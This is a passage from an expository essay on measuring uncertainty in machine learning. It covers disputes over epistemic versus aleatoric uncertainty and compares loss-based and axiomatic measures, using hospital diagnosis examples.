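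Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that bias of this kind is part of EU, and that methods that ignore it overestimate AU and underestimate EU. Alamri and colleagues reply that bias is a comparison with reality, not a form of uncertainty. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters in practice because a hospital that mistakes the 1 bit for chance will have no reason to look for a better model.

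Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that epistemic uncertainty cannot be both mutual information and the part of uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. Suppose all of a hospital's records are of adults. The disease affects either every child or none, and the doctor thinks both equally likely. For a child, the mutual information is 1 bit. It stays at 1 bit however many adults the hospital records, but a single child's record would reduce it to zero.

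Young therefore divides EU into a part that more data from the same source can remove and a part that only a different source can remove. The problem remains even if the records include a few children. If one patient in 10,000 is a child, MI for a child still averages 0.90 bits after a thousand records.

New information can even increase MI. Suppose half of all patients carry a certain gene variant, and half of carriers and half of non-carriers are ill. Learning whether a patient is a carrier then doesn't change the probability that the patient is ill, so MI is zero. If a test shows that the patient has either the variant or the illness but not both, learning whether the patient is a carrier would reveal whether the patient is ill. MI rises to 1 bit, although TU has not changed.

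These examples count against defining EU as whatever more data removes, but Young grants that the definition and MI agree again if "data" includes every possible observation. Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already defined the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty relative to a setting. Sale, Nikita Kotelevskii, Maxim Panov and Hüllermeier defend the distinction in a 2026 paper, calling it "meaningful and indispensable" in the title. According to Alamri and colleagues, the four blame the problems on the limits of current mathematical frameworks and accept that the dividing line depends on the model.

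*What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026), which Sale and Hüllermeier co-wrote, also says that the classification of a source of uncertainty depends on the task and the modelling assumptions. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) adds that, for "many practical sources of uncertainty", a richer model can sometimes explain what a simpler one treats as noise.

A distinction can depend on the setting and still be well defined. Whether a train is moving depends on the frame of reference, but the question has a definite answer in each frame. Once the record, the model family and the source of data are fixed, the doctor can learn much more about the new disease than about the well-studied one. The critics are right that a hospital can't work out which data to collect just by calling its uncertainty "epistemic". Kirchhof and colleagues ask researchers to say exactly what they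 mean by the terms and which task an estimate is meant to help with, rather than to abolish the terms.

### The case for axioms

Deriving a measure from a loss requires someone to choose the loss, which Bickford Smith and colleagues admit can be hard in practice. In principle, they derive the loss from preferences that satisfy John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's rationality axioms, much as Alamri and colleagues appeal to Savage's postulates. Both groups therefore rely on axioms, though about choices rather than measures. Axioms about choices arguably have better support. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could keep paying to swap one for the next, whereas violating A5 has no such cost.

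But the axioms of rational choice do not determine which loss to use. Alamri and colleagues favor log loss because it is sensitive near 0 and 1. Wanting that sensitivity is a requirement about how a measure should behave, as A5 is, and the two requirements conflict.

The two approaches meet when a hospital does not know how doctors will use its predictions. Suppose each doctor prescribes the drug when θ exceeds some threshold t, so the lowest expected cost is the smaller of θ and t. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, this cost averages

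∫₀¹ min(θ, t) dt = θ − θ²/2,

and the recipe gives an EU of ½ Var(θ). For two outcomes, using squared loss, as A5 requires, therefore amounts to treating all thresholds alike. Log loss instead weights each threshold in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), which favors thresholds near 0 and 1. That suits a dangerous disease that doctors would treat even at a 1% risk. So an axiom can stand in for a range of decisions that nobody has specified.

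Testing a measure against axioms also reveals consequences of its loss that are easy to miss. A hospital might choose zero-one loss because it counts wrong diagnoses. By checking the resulting measure against the "only if" half of A1, the hospital would learn that EU can be zero while θ is still uncertain. In the label-wise paper, Sale and colleagues derive their measures from losses and then test them against the axioms.

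Every loss-based measure of EU, including the one for the drug decision, satisfies A0, the original A1 and the weak A3. The measure for the drug decision violates A5 and the "only if" half of A1, so these cannot be requirements for every use.

Finally, a measure may have a use that does not come with a loss for each prediction. Hofman and colleagues point out that when a classifier refuses uncertain cases, its performance depends on how it orders the cases, so no loss can be assigned to a single case. They could still prove which loss gives the best order. Recognising unfamiliar images is harder to fit into the theory. A hospital can weigh false alarms against missed detections, but those weights do not determine how to score a diagnosis, and so do not determine a measure of EU. The axioms offer little guidance here either, since variance satisfies more of them than MI but was no better at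 detecting unfamiliar images.
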